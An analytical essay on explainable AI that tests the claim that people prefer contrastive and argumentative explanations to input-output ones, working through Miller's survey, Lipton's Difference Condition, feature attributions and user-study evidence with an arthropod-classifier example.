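# The case that people prefer contrastive and argumentative explanations to functional ones

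## What the claim says and the kinds of explanation it compares

Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods produce many kinds of explanation, including highlighted words, charts of influential inputs, written reasons and dialogues, and researchers disagree about which kinds suit people best. One common position is that people prefer contrastive or argumentative explanations to "functional" ones. Contrastive explanations give the reasons for one outcome rather than another, argumentative explanations give reasons for and against an outcome, and functional explanations describe how a system's inputs led to its output.

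In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) proposed a new way to explain neural networks. They criticised most existing methods for describing only the role that inputs play towards outputs. They called such explanations "flat" and objected that they give little idea of how the network got from input to output, and that the focus on "functional, input-output behaviour" "disregards the human perspective on explanations". For the second objection, they cited Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences. They also cited a social psychology paper, Antaki and Leudar's *Explaining in conversation* (1992), to support the view that argumentative explanations are suitable to humans.

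Neither Miller nor Antaki and Leudar tested which explanations people prefer. Miller gathered findings from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and argued from them that machine explanations should follow human ones. Antaki and Leudar analysed the explanations in one conversation and found that most of the apparent statements of cause were speakers backing up their own claims. This is evidence about what speakers do, but it doesn't show whether listeners prefer such explanations or would want them from a machine.

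The claim has also been worded more strongly over time. In the survey, Miller presented it only as arguable that laypeople would probably find contrastive explanations more natural and useful. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Sokol and Flach wrote of "humans' preference for contrastive explanations", which they thought perhaps the most influential of Miller's observations. The position still has supporters. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller (who wrote the survey) and colleagues advocate using formal argumentation to build systems that rank several hypotheses and show the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one.

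### The basic terms

The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Anyone who asks such a question takes something for granted. For example, someone who asks "why is image J labelled as a spider?" already accepts that the image has that label. Most of this literature defines a cause as something without which the outcome would not have happened.

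Miller borrows two more terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative outcome that the explainee had in mind. If the explainee expected a beetle, then "spider" is the fact and "beetle" is the foil. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this fact rather than that foil?" by citing what made the difference. A counterfactual explanation is closely related, but it describes imagined causes by stating how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change.

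Most of the "flat" explanations that Albini and colleagues complained about are feature attributions. A feature is one property of the input, such as a word in a text or the number of legs on an animal, and a feature attribution gives each feature a positive or negative score for its influence on the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to get the scores. The simplest is to delete or mask one piece of the input and measure how much the output moves. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case, and reads the scores off the simple model. SHAP, from 2017, uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. For a system with a set $N$ of $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

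$$\phi_i = \sum_{B \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|B|!\,(n-|B|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B)\bigr]$$

where $f(B)$ is the system's output when it has only the features in $B$ to go on. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $B$. The fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. So the score is an average contribution, and all the scores together add up to the gap between the output with every feature and the output with none.

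### One output, explained three ways

Miller's survey has a small running example, an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. It works from a lay model of four types:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

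The system labels image J as a spider. To give the example something to argue over, suppose that only five eyes are visible in the photograph, a detail that is not in Miller's version. Suppose too that the system's output for "spider" is 0.25 before it has any features to go on and 0.90 for image J. A feature attribution then shares out the difference of 0.65. These scores are invented:

| Feature of image J | Score towards "spider" (invented) |
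|---|---|
| Eight legs | +0.35 |
| No wings | +0.20 |
| No compound eyes | +0.20 |
| No stinger | +0.02 |
| Five visible eyes | −0.12 |

Now suppose the explainee asks "why not a beetle?" The contrastive answer is much shorter: the animal in image J has eight legs, and beetles have six. The explainer doesn't need to mention wings, eyes or stingers. Which features matter depends on the question. If the picture showed a bee and the explainee had expected a fly, the explainer would have to mention the stinger or the second pair of wings, since both insects have six legs.

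An argumentative explanation presents reasons on both sides and shows how they bear on each other. For image J, the reasons for calling the animal a spider might be that it has eight legs, no wings and no compound eyes. A reason against is that only five eyes are visible, which is the number a bee or a fly has. But bees and flies have wings and compound eyes, which this animal lacks, and a spider's other eyes may face away from the camera. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of AI that studies arguments formally, would draw this as an argument graph, in which points represent reasons and arrows between them represent attack or support. The reason about the five eyes attacks the conclusion that the animal is a spider, and the reply attacks that reason.

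In Miller's example, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. Psychologists use "functional" (or "teleological") for explanations of what a thing is for, like that reply. People often favour such explanations, so the claim about "functional" explanations could hold only for the input-output sense of the word.

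### Where the three forms overlap

The three explanations of image J differ partly in presentation. Anyone can read the score table as an argument with four reasons for "spider" and one against, each with a weight. Albini and colleagues describe the scores from LIME and SHAP as "a form of weighted pro/con evidence", and they chose those two methods for comparison because of this "argumentative spirit". Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, also count contrastive explanations as argumentative, since these identify reasons for and against an output. But the score table lists −0.12 for the five eyes without a reply explaining why this should not worry the explainee.

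The fact and the foil can also both be arguments, as in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021), where an explanation gives the reasons one argument is acceptable and the other is not. Argument graphs record which arguments conflict, so the explainer can sometimes work out the foil from the graph when the explainee has not stated one.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, combine all three forms in one explanation. In their toy example, a system must classify an animal as a zebra, a horse or a tiger, given that it has stripes and eats plants. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Both features support "zebra", which rises to 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one feature for them and one against, and stay at 0.5. To explain why the answer is zebra rather than horse, one of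 their methods removes a feature and measures how the gap of 0.375 between the two changes. Without the stripes, zebra and horse both come out at 0.75 and the gap disappears, so stripes get a score of +0.375. Without the plant-eating, zebra falls to 0.75 and horse to 0.25, which widens the gap to 0.5, so plant-eating gets −0.125. With tiger as the foil, the two scores swap. The result is a list of feature scores that explain a contrast and are computed from an argument graph.

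So the headline claim cannot really be about scores versus arguments. Albini and colleagues' most specific objection was that functional explanations leave out what happens between a network's inputs and its output. Their own method treats neurons, or groups of neurons, as arguments. In the simplest version, one neuron supports another if its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. This gives a tree that runs from the inputs through the network's inner layers to the output. For one news article the tree held 73 arguments, so they showed users only the three strongest supporters and attackers. Such an explanation differs from those of LIME or SHAP in both depth and argumentative layout, so if people preferred it, it would be hard to know which difference was responsible.

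It is also not clear that Miller was asking for depth. Miller holds that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, which is not necessarily an explanation, because people expect someone to select the one or two causes that matter to them. By that standard, a deep chain of causes can be as poor an explanation as a flat list.

The complaint that most methods are flat was also fairer in 2020 than it is now. Sun describes how work on language models has shifted from highlighting input words towards freely written explanations and step-by-step reasoning. A language model can write any of the three spider explanations on request. But an explanation in any form can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, which is Sun's term for matching the model's actual computation.

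### Four outcomes that the claim mixes

"Suitable to humans" is vague, and people who repeat the claim switch between at least four meanings. The first is preference, meaning which explanation people choose or rate higher when asked. The second is how easy an explanation is to read and grasp. The third is measured understanding, meaning how well people can predict or correct the system afterwards, as opposed to how well they feel they understand it. The fourth is trust. In a trial with 72 people, Albini and colleagues compared their explanations with LIME and SHAP on ease of understanding, insight and trust, which are easy to lump together as what people like.

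People can be equally satisfied with two kinds of explanation even when one helps them more, so a survey of satisfaction alone can miss the difference. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. Everyone did ten practice problems and then ten test problems without help. During practice, one group got no explanations. A second got informative ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. On the test, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. The advantage over empty explanations was statistically clear. The advantage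 over no explanation was clear only in the bonus payments for accuracy, which did not distinguish between errors of four years or more. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) likewise finds that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but not interchangeable. In one comparison it cites, how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with how much they trusted it, but only modestly with how accurate they were at the task.

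Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether people accept the system's advice. Someone may trust a system little and still have to use it. More trust is not always better, since the system may be wrong. Designers usually want appropriate reliance, commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but no consensus on which metric to use.

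Simple agreement with the system is not an adequate metric for explanations. Suppose the arthropod system labels 100 images and gets 90 right. An entomologist who accepts every label will also be right 90 times but will have caught none of the ten errors. A better metric is whether an explanation helps the entomologist reject the ten wrong labels and accept the other 90.

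## Miller's argument that machine explanations should follow human ones

The argument that runs through Miller's survey goes roughly like this:

1. Explanations of AI decisions are for people.
2. Researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and experts in a model are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.
3. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know a lot about how people explain things to each other.
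4. People expect the same kind of explanation from a machine as from a person.

Miller concludes that designers should build on what those fields have found, but he states this with varying force. Near the start, he says only that human explanation is a good place to begin. A few pages later he calls the main findings "imperative in many applications", and in the last section he grants that designers won't be able to use them everywhere.

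Hardly anyone disputes that explanations are for people, although Sokol and Flach note in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that another algorithm could also receive them. A rejected loan applicant, the programmer who built the system and the regulator who checks it may each need a different explanation.

### The count behind "inmates running the asylum"

The evidence that researchers relied on intuition comes from a short workshop paper, *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). The paper takes its theme from Alan Cooper, who argued in a book on software design that programs are often hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. Cooper called this "the inmates running the asylum", and Miller and colleagues thought explainable AI risked the same problem.

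To check, they went through 23 papers on a reading list that people in the field had helped compile for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one, a survey of psychological research on explanation, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. They scored a paper 0 for social science if it cited no behavioural research on how people explain, 1 if it cited some, and 2 if it also took its method of generating explanations from that research. Eleven of the 17 scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The last paper had a reference they couldn't find. They also noted which of the 17 had used data from human behaviour to evaluate their explanations. Three were surveys or position papers with nothing to evaluate, and four of the other 14 had used such data.

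The paper-by-paper scores in their appendix show no overlap between the four papers that tested explanations on people and the five that cited the social science, a pattern they don't discuss. Miller and colleagues praise one of the four that ran tests, the paper on the feature attribution method LIME, because its developers had worked out how people judge explanations through their own series of experiments. So a zero for citations doesn't mean the researchers were guessing. The only on-topic paper to score 2 was a survey.

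They call the count "merely illustrative", which is fair. It supports the claim that few researchers were drawing on social science, but it doesn't show whether experts misjudge what helps laypeople. Testing that would require comparing experts' predictions with how laypeople actually do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite a study that comes close. It showed that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to create. If experts misjudge their own understanding, there is little reason to trust their guesses about other people's.

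### The four findings

Miller picked out four findings that AI researchers should know about:

- **Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had in mind.
- **Explanations are selected.** An event may have countless causes, and people pick out one or two, with some bias in which ones they pick.
- **Causes matter more than statistics.** Miller's own heading is "Probabilities probably don't matter". A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. It would help to add why most of them did, and it would help more to tell her why she did.
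- **Explanations are social.** The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation or some other interaction, and fits it to what the explainee seems to know already.

The first finding is about the questions people ask. Miller tentatively adds that laypeople will prefer contrastive answers, on the grounds that people seem to be "cognitively wired" for contrast. In the third finding, Miller claims only that citing a probability explains less than citing a cause, not that it is unimportant whether an explanation is likely to be true.

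Miller draws on these findings to distinguish explaining from displaying a chain of causes. A program that prints the chain leaves the user to select the relevant causes and make sense of them. Miller thinks finding the causes is often the easiest part of explaining, because they are already laid out in the system. This is truer of planning programs and rule-based systems than of neural networks, where finding what caused an output is itself a research problem.

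A long list of causes can also weaken an explanation. Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. People who also read irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions, higher for 3 hours and lower for 31. Miller infers that less relevant links in a causal chain may dilute the relevant ones. But in a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told people that the facts were selected at random, and the effect disappeared. People had apparently assumed that nobody would mention a fact without a reason. So a table of feature scores might dilute less if users knew that the program prints every feature, relevant or not.

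Miller limits the survey to "everyday" explanations, meaning explanations of why a particular event or decision came about. It touches only briefly on explanations of general relationships, such as those in science. Miller's reason is that users lose trust when they can't follow particular decisions, and that they aren't trying to build a general theory of the system. The argument therefore covers an entomologist who asks why the system labelled image J as a spider, but not obviously one who asks what sort of picture the system gets wrong.

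### Do people expect the same from machines?

Miller bases the premise about expectations on de Graaf and Malle, who argued in 2017 that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. People apply these terms freely. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

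Albrecht and co-authors tested the premise on cars in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025). They asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 people to judge the explanations. People's ratings of the explanations didn't depend on whether the car was autonomous or had a human driver, which supports the premise. But they rated explanations in terms of purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, so the expectations people carry over to machines aren't necessarily for contrastive explanations.

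*How Do Artificial Agents Think?* (Chaminade, 2017), however, reviewed behavioural and neurophysiological studies and concluded that people do not naturally treat artificial agents as having intentions. Both results could be right. A car has a destination whoever drives it, so people can explain a turn by its purpose without thinking the car has a mind.

Much of the psychology in Miller's survey is about human actions, but an image classifier doesn't act in pursuit of goals. Miller partly allows for this. He suggests that most questions to a classifier will be about why an item belongs in one group rather than another, whereas people may more often ask a search-and-rescue robot about its goals. The findings about contrast and conversation also apply beyond actions, since people ask why physical events happen too. I think this answers the objection well enough for contrast and selection, but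 much less well for anything that depends on beliefs and desires.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, raise a problem with classifiers that has nothing to do with intentions. A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change to the input that would change the output:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one, $d$ measures the distance between them, $f$ is the network and $y'$ is the new output. For a loan, the result might be that the bank refused an applicant earning £30,000 and would have accepted one earning £45,000. Browne and Swift agree that this is a good explanation and that it fits Miller's principles. But the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network confidently wrong. In a well-known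 case, noise too faint to see changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

One could object that the noise alters many pixels at once, so it isn't selective in Miller's sense. Browne and Swift respond with an experiment by Su and colleagues, who changed one pixel per image and got the network to mislabel most of the images. One pixel is as selective as a cause can be, yet it explains nothing to a person, because a pixel doesn't mean anything the way an income does.

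Miller's principles can accommodate this, since a social explanation has to use terms that its recipient understands. But people who explain things to each other already share a vocabulary, while a network that works on pixels has to acquire one. Miller suggests giving the system a second, more abstract model of its own decisions, used only to explain them. He accepts that this model may be only an approximation, so the explanation could be easy to follow and still differ from what the network did.

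### Why a habit is not yet a standard

Even if people explain in these ways and expect machines to do the same, machines shouldn't necessarily do so, because some of these habits are biases. In *Explainable AI*, a set of slides for a talk, Miller (2021) gives the example of a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Pregnancy would account for all three, and the doctor puts its probability at 15%. The alternative is that the patient has stopped exercising (80%) and has both mononucleosis (50%) and a stomach virus (50%). If these are independent, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Pregnancy is therefore the simpler but less likely explanation, and in experiments with similar stories, people tended to prefer the simpler explanation.

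Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, ask whether an explanation system should exploit limitations like this or protect people from them. They also cite Koehler's finding that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think it more likely to be true. So a system that explains a wrong answer may make that answer more believable, whatever form the explanation takes.

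Miller's survey leans towards exploiting the limitation in at least one place. Miller suggests that a less likely explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one, if it is more convincing and the aim is to get the explainee to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the two sides then have different goals, since the explainer wants trust and the explainee wants to understand the decision. Once the goals differ, the fact that people find an explanation convincing is no longer a reason to think it serves them, and someone other than the explainee decides which actions are positive. In the arthropod example, convincing explanations of the ten wrong labels would make it harder for the entomologist to reject them.

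In Miller's defence, the remark is hedged, and the survey contains reasons not to act on it. In the survey, Miller treats truth, or at least likelihood, as necessary for a good explanation, and recommends rules of conversation that include saying only what you believe. Miller also predicts that people who know a system is trying to win their trust will be sceptical of its explanations. By 2023, Miller no longer wanted systems to defend a single recommendation.

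In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) had already described how the problem could build up without anyone intending to mislead. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it is made less faithful to suit the user. People tend to trust and understand explanations that match their expectations. If their picture of the system is wrong, an explanation can score well in a user study because it matches that picture. Researchers then publish the methods that score best, and others imitate them.

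Herman's main remedy has two steps. The designer first makes the most faithful explanation possible in a given format, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then adapts it to people, perhaps by cutting everything below level 10. The designer can then compare the two versions to see what was lost in the simplification, though this doesn't guarantee that the cut is harmless. Miller's findings could still be used, but only to guide the second step.

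Separating an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness to the model matters because human explanations are not always accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausible explanations as modelled on the stories people tell after the fact to justify what they did. The paper treats plausibility as distinct from faithfulness and as one aim an explainer may have, alongside others such as teaching or assigning blame. On that view, whether machines should explain as people do depends on the explainer's aim. A designer who wants to teach has good reason to copy how people tailor explanations to a listener, but much less reason to copy how they justify their own actions.

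Miller's argument is most defensible if the findings about human explanation are read as hypotheses about what will help. Citing only some of the causes, for instance, might be a bias that hides important ones or a sensible way to save effort, and only measuring people's understanding can settle which it is in a given case. Miller and colleagues did call for tests on people, though they didn't think every paper needed one.

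### People who need the whole account

Weld and Bansal recount a case in which a short answer might have missed the most important fact about a model. Caruana and colleagues had built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Each feature contributed separately to the predicted risk, and doctors could look up its contribution on a graph. The graph for asthma showed that it lowered the risk, the opposite of what doctors would expect. This was probably because asthma patients typically receive prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not received that care. If a doctor had asked only why one patient was low risk rather than high risk, the answer "because she is young" could have been true, contrastive and well selected without revealing the problem with asthma.

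Another reason for auditors to want more than a selection is that the explainer may have chosen it to conceal something. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. This is true, but the bank doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she had been a man.

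Even ordinary users sometimes do better with fuller explanations. Miller's survey reports an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate idea of how the recommender worked, though they took more effort to understand. People liked the sound but incomplete ones least, and asked for more clarification. An explanation that gives one or two true causes out of many would also be sound but incomplete, so this result counts against the advice to select. It isn't decisive, because an explanation can leave causes out without choosing the ones that answer a person's question. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be sound and complete without overwhelming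 people, and Miller observes that these aims conflict.

Miller can reply that the survey covers only everyday explanations, and that an explainee who wants more can ask for it. Weld and Bansal also favour interactive explanations that let users drill down until they are satisfied. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review that builds on Miller's four findings, likewise expects users to keep asking follow-up questions until they are satisfied. This works for a programmer who knows what to look for, but less well for people who are satisfied too soon and so have no reason to ask more. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation, unlike the model itself, doesn't conflict with the doctor's own view of the case.

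### How far the field took the advice

By 2021 the survey had become a standard reference. Sokol and Flach wrote that Miller's findings had "arguably reshaped the field", because much of the later research considered the goals and expectations of the person receiving the explanation. In his 2021 slides, Miller reported "good results" from applying the findings to credit scoring, search and rescue, illegal fishing and game playing, but gave no figures.

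Martens and colleagues gave a harsher assessment in 2025, writing that the interests of researchers arguably still drive the field more than the needs of users do. They cite the "inmates" paper for this, so it is a judgement by experienced researchers rather than a new measurement.

Suh and colleagues made a new measurement. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share must be higher, because their search terms would miss, for example, an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7%, but they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had evaluated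 with users. They also wrongly describe the 2017 count as finding no tests with people. Still, on any of these figures, only a minority of papers test their explanations on people.

The tests were often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited the "inmates" paper, and those were hardly more likely to follow its advice, as only six of them had tested their explanations on people.

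## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

Miller's first finding, that explanations are contrastive, began as a claim in philosophy about what why-questions mean. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen discussed the question "why did Adam eat the apple?", an example he credited to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson. The asker may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" answers the first question but not the second, since another fruit would also have satisfied his hunger. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, adds that this reply answers the third only if Satan wasn't hungry.

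Van Fraassen gave contrastive questions the general form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives of which only P is true. A good answer has to be true and relevant to P. Van Fraassen treated relevance as separate from the set of alternatives, so naming the alternatives does not by itself determine what counts as an answer.

Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in 1981 using a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton reputedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all.

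Germund Hesslow used the comparison to choose among causes. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and a lack of sprinklers, yet most people would cite only the cigarette. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) sets out Hesslow's two tests for a cause. First, the other barns in the comparison would also have burned if the cause had been present there. Second, this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first test, because other barns are full of it and don't burn. The cigarette passes both. The result depends on which barns go into the comparison. If we compare this barn with others where people often drop cigarettes on damp hay, the explanation would be its dry hay. Comparing this barn with ordinary ones favours whatever was abnormal about it.

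### Lipton's Difference Condition

The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and such histories are always enormous. *Causal Explanation* describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. These have causes of their own, going back as far as the driver's childhood and the birth of his grandmother.

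To explain why P happened rather than Q, Lewis narrowed this history to causes of P that would not have been causes of Q if Q had happened. His example was his 1979 visit to Monash University in Melbourne. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Having good friends at Monash doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends at Oxford too.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that the rule allows bad explanations. Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, but it would still pass Lewis's test, since an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The rule could instead be applied to kinds of cause, such as invitations in general, but then it excludes good explanations. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a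 cause of his going to Oxford, so the rule would reject the Monash invitation even when Oxford never sent one.

Lipton's replacement, the Difference Condition, concerns what actually happened. An explainer who wants to say why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped to cause P, and the history of not-Q must contain no "corresponding event". Not-Q is the fact that Q didn't happen, and its history is the actual events that led to that. In the example, the cause of P is the invitation from Monash, and the absent event is an invitation from Oxford. If Oxford also invited Lewis, the corresponding event isn't absent, so the Monash invitation doesn't explain why P happened rather than Q.

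Lipton modelled this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one respect. The condition therefore also works when both things could have happened. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause, if Jones didn't have syphilis, but not if he did. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food explains why India had one when other drought-stricken countries did not.

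Contrastive explanations are practical because the explainer can leave out everything the two cases share. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete account of the smoke would list many things the engine also needs to run, and removing one of them might only stop the car. The answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is much more likely to identify the fault.

Lipton left several problems open. One is what makes an absent event count as "corresponding". For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't explain why he didn't go to Oxford. *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) proposes a small change to the condition to explain why only a few of the countless things that don't happen belong in explanations. Another is what to cite when the fact and the foil differ in several ways, as Lipton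 thought they nearly always do.

### How much work the contrast does

Miller's table of arthropods illustrates this last problem. Its four types form six pairs, and the table below lists how the two types in each pair differ. It uses the standard values for each type and ignores the spider's hidden eyes in image J.

| Fact and foil | Features that differ | Features they share |
|---|---|---|
| Fly and beetle | number of eyes | legs, stinger, compound eyes, wings |
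| Bee and fly | stinger, wings | legs, number of eyes, compound eyes |
| Bee and beetle | stinger, number of eyes, wings | legs, compound eyes |
| Spider and beetle | legs, number of eyes, compound eyes, wings | stinger |
| Spider and fly | legs, number of eyes, compound eyes, wings | stinger |
| Spider and bee | all five | none |

If the system labels an image as a fly and the entomologist expected a beetle, the contrast alone determines the explanation, because the only difference is that the animal has five eyes and beetles have two. For a spider and a beetle, the contrast rules out only the stinger and leaves four differences, yet the system in Miller's survey cites only the eight legs. The Difference Condition gives no reason to favour legs over wings, so the choice depends on some further principle. Perhaps legs are easier to see, or the explainer assumes that everyone knows spiders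 have eight.

So the contrast accounts for one of the four features left out of the answer, and selection accounts for the other three. If people in an experiment preferred "it has eight legs and beetles have six" to a table of five scores, that wouldn't by itself show that they prefer contrastive explanations, because they might be responding to the answer's shortness rather than to the contrast.

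A contrast removes more from an explanation when the two cases are alike. Lipton held that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and foil with largely similar histories, against which the differences stand out. People may well ask most often about outcomes that are easy to confuse, where a contrast helps most, but it removes nothing from an explanation of why something is a spider rather than a bee.

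### Miller's version for machines

Miller used structural causal models to turn the Difference Condition into a definition that a program could apply. Such a model has variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from the others. In the arthropod model, the output $O$ depends on the number of legs $L$, the stinger $S$, the number of eyes $E$, the compound eyes $C$ and the number of wings $W$. The function for $O$ looks up these five values in the table and returns "unknown" if no row matches.

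Miller uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause. Roughly, a set of variables with their present values is an actual cause of an event if the event would not have occurred had those values been different. The set must also have no unnecessary members. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

A contrastive cause is then a pair, written $\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$, where $X$ is one or more variables, $x$ their real values and $y$ their values in an imagined case. It has to meet five conditions:

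1. $X = x$ is a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil is not true.
3. $X = y$ would be a partial cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
4. $X = x$ and $X = y$ have no values in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's difference. Miller's example asks why the system labelled an image as a bee rather than a fly. With the features in the order $L, S, E, C, W$, the two relevant rows are

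$$F_O(6, \text{yes}, 5, \text{yes}, 4) = \text{bee}, \qquad F_O(6, \text{no}, 5, \text{yes}, 2) = \text{fly}$$

Changing any single value in the first row stops the output from being "bee". For instance, without the stinger the row becomes $(6, \text{no}, 5, \text{yes}, 4)$, which is not in the table, so the output is "unknown". Each of the five values is therefore an actual cause of "bee" by itself, and by the same reasoning each value in the second row would be an actual cause of "fly". Legs, number of eyes and compound eyes have the same values in both rows and fail the fourth condition. That leaves two contrastive causes:

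$$\langle S = \text{yes},\; S = \text{no} \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad \langle W = 4,\; W = 2 \rangle$$

The fifth condition doesn't merge these into a single pair, because an actual cause has to be minimal. Removing the stinger is enough to undo "bee", so the stinger and the wings together contain an unnecessary part.

The same calculation for a spider and a beetle gives four contrastive causes, so the formal version, like Lipton's, gives the explainer more causes than they need. Miller's account of explanation, as opposed to cause, also considers what the explainee already knows. If the entomologist has noticed that the animal has no wings, the explainer has little reason to mention it.

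These are causes of the label, not of the animal. A real spider's genes make it a spider and give it eight legs, but the classifier assigns the label because of the legs. Miller accepts that a model of the real causes might explain more, but most classifiers don't have one.

### Foils and counterfactuals

A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual, in Miller's survey, is a hypothetical case in which the cause is missing. When the entomologist asks why image J is a spider rather than a beetle, the foil is the label "beetle", and a counterfactual is the same picture without the eight legs. Miller's later paper blurs this distinction slightly by calling any question of the form "why P rather than Q?" a "counterfactual question", on the grounds that Q is hypothetical.

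Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are also easy to confuse. A counterfactual explanation has to give changes that would produce the other output, and these can include more than the difference a contrastive explanation cites.

The two kinds of explanation coincide for a fly and a beetle. The animal has five eyes where a beetle has two, and if the system had counted two, it would have returned "beetle". The explanations differ for a spider and a beetle. "It has eight legs and beetles have six" satisfies the Difference Condition, but if the animal had six legs and nothing else changed, the system would return "unknown". It would return "beetle" only if the legs, the number of eyes, the compound eyes and the wings all changed. An entomologist who concluded from the contrastive explanation that legs alone determine the classification would make wrong predictions, so a correct contrastive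 explanation can still leave someone with a poor understanding of the system.

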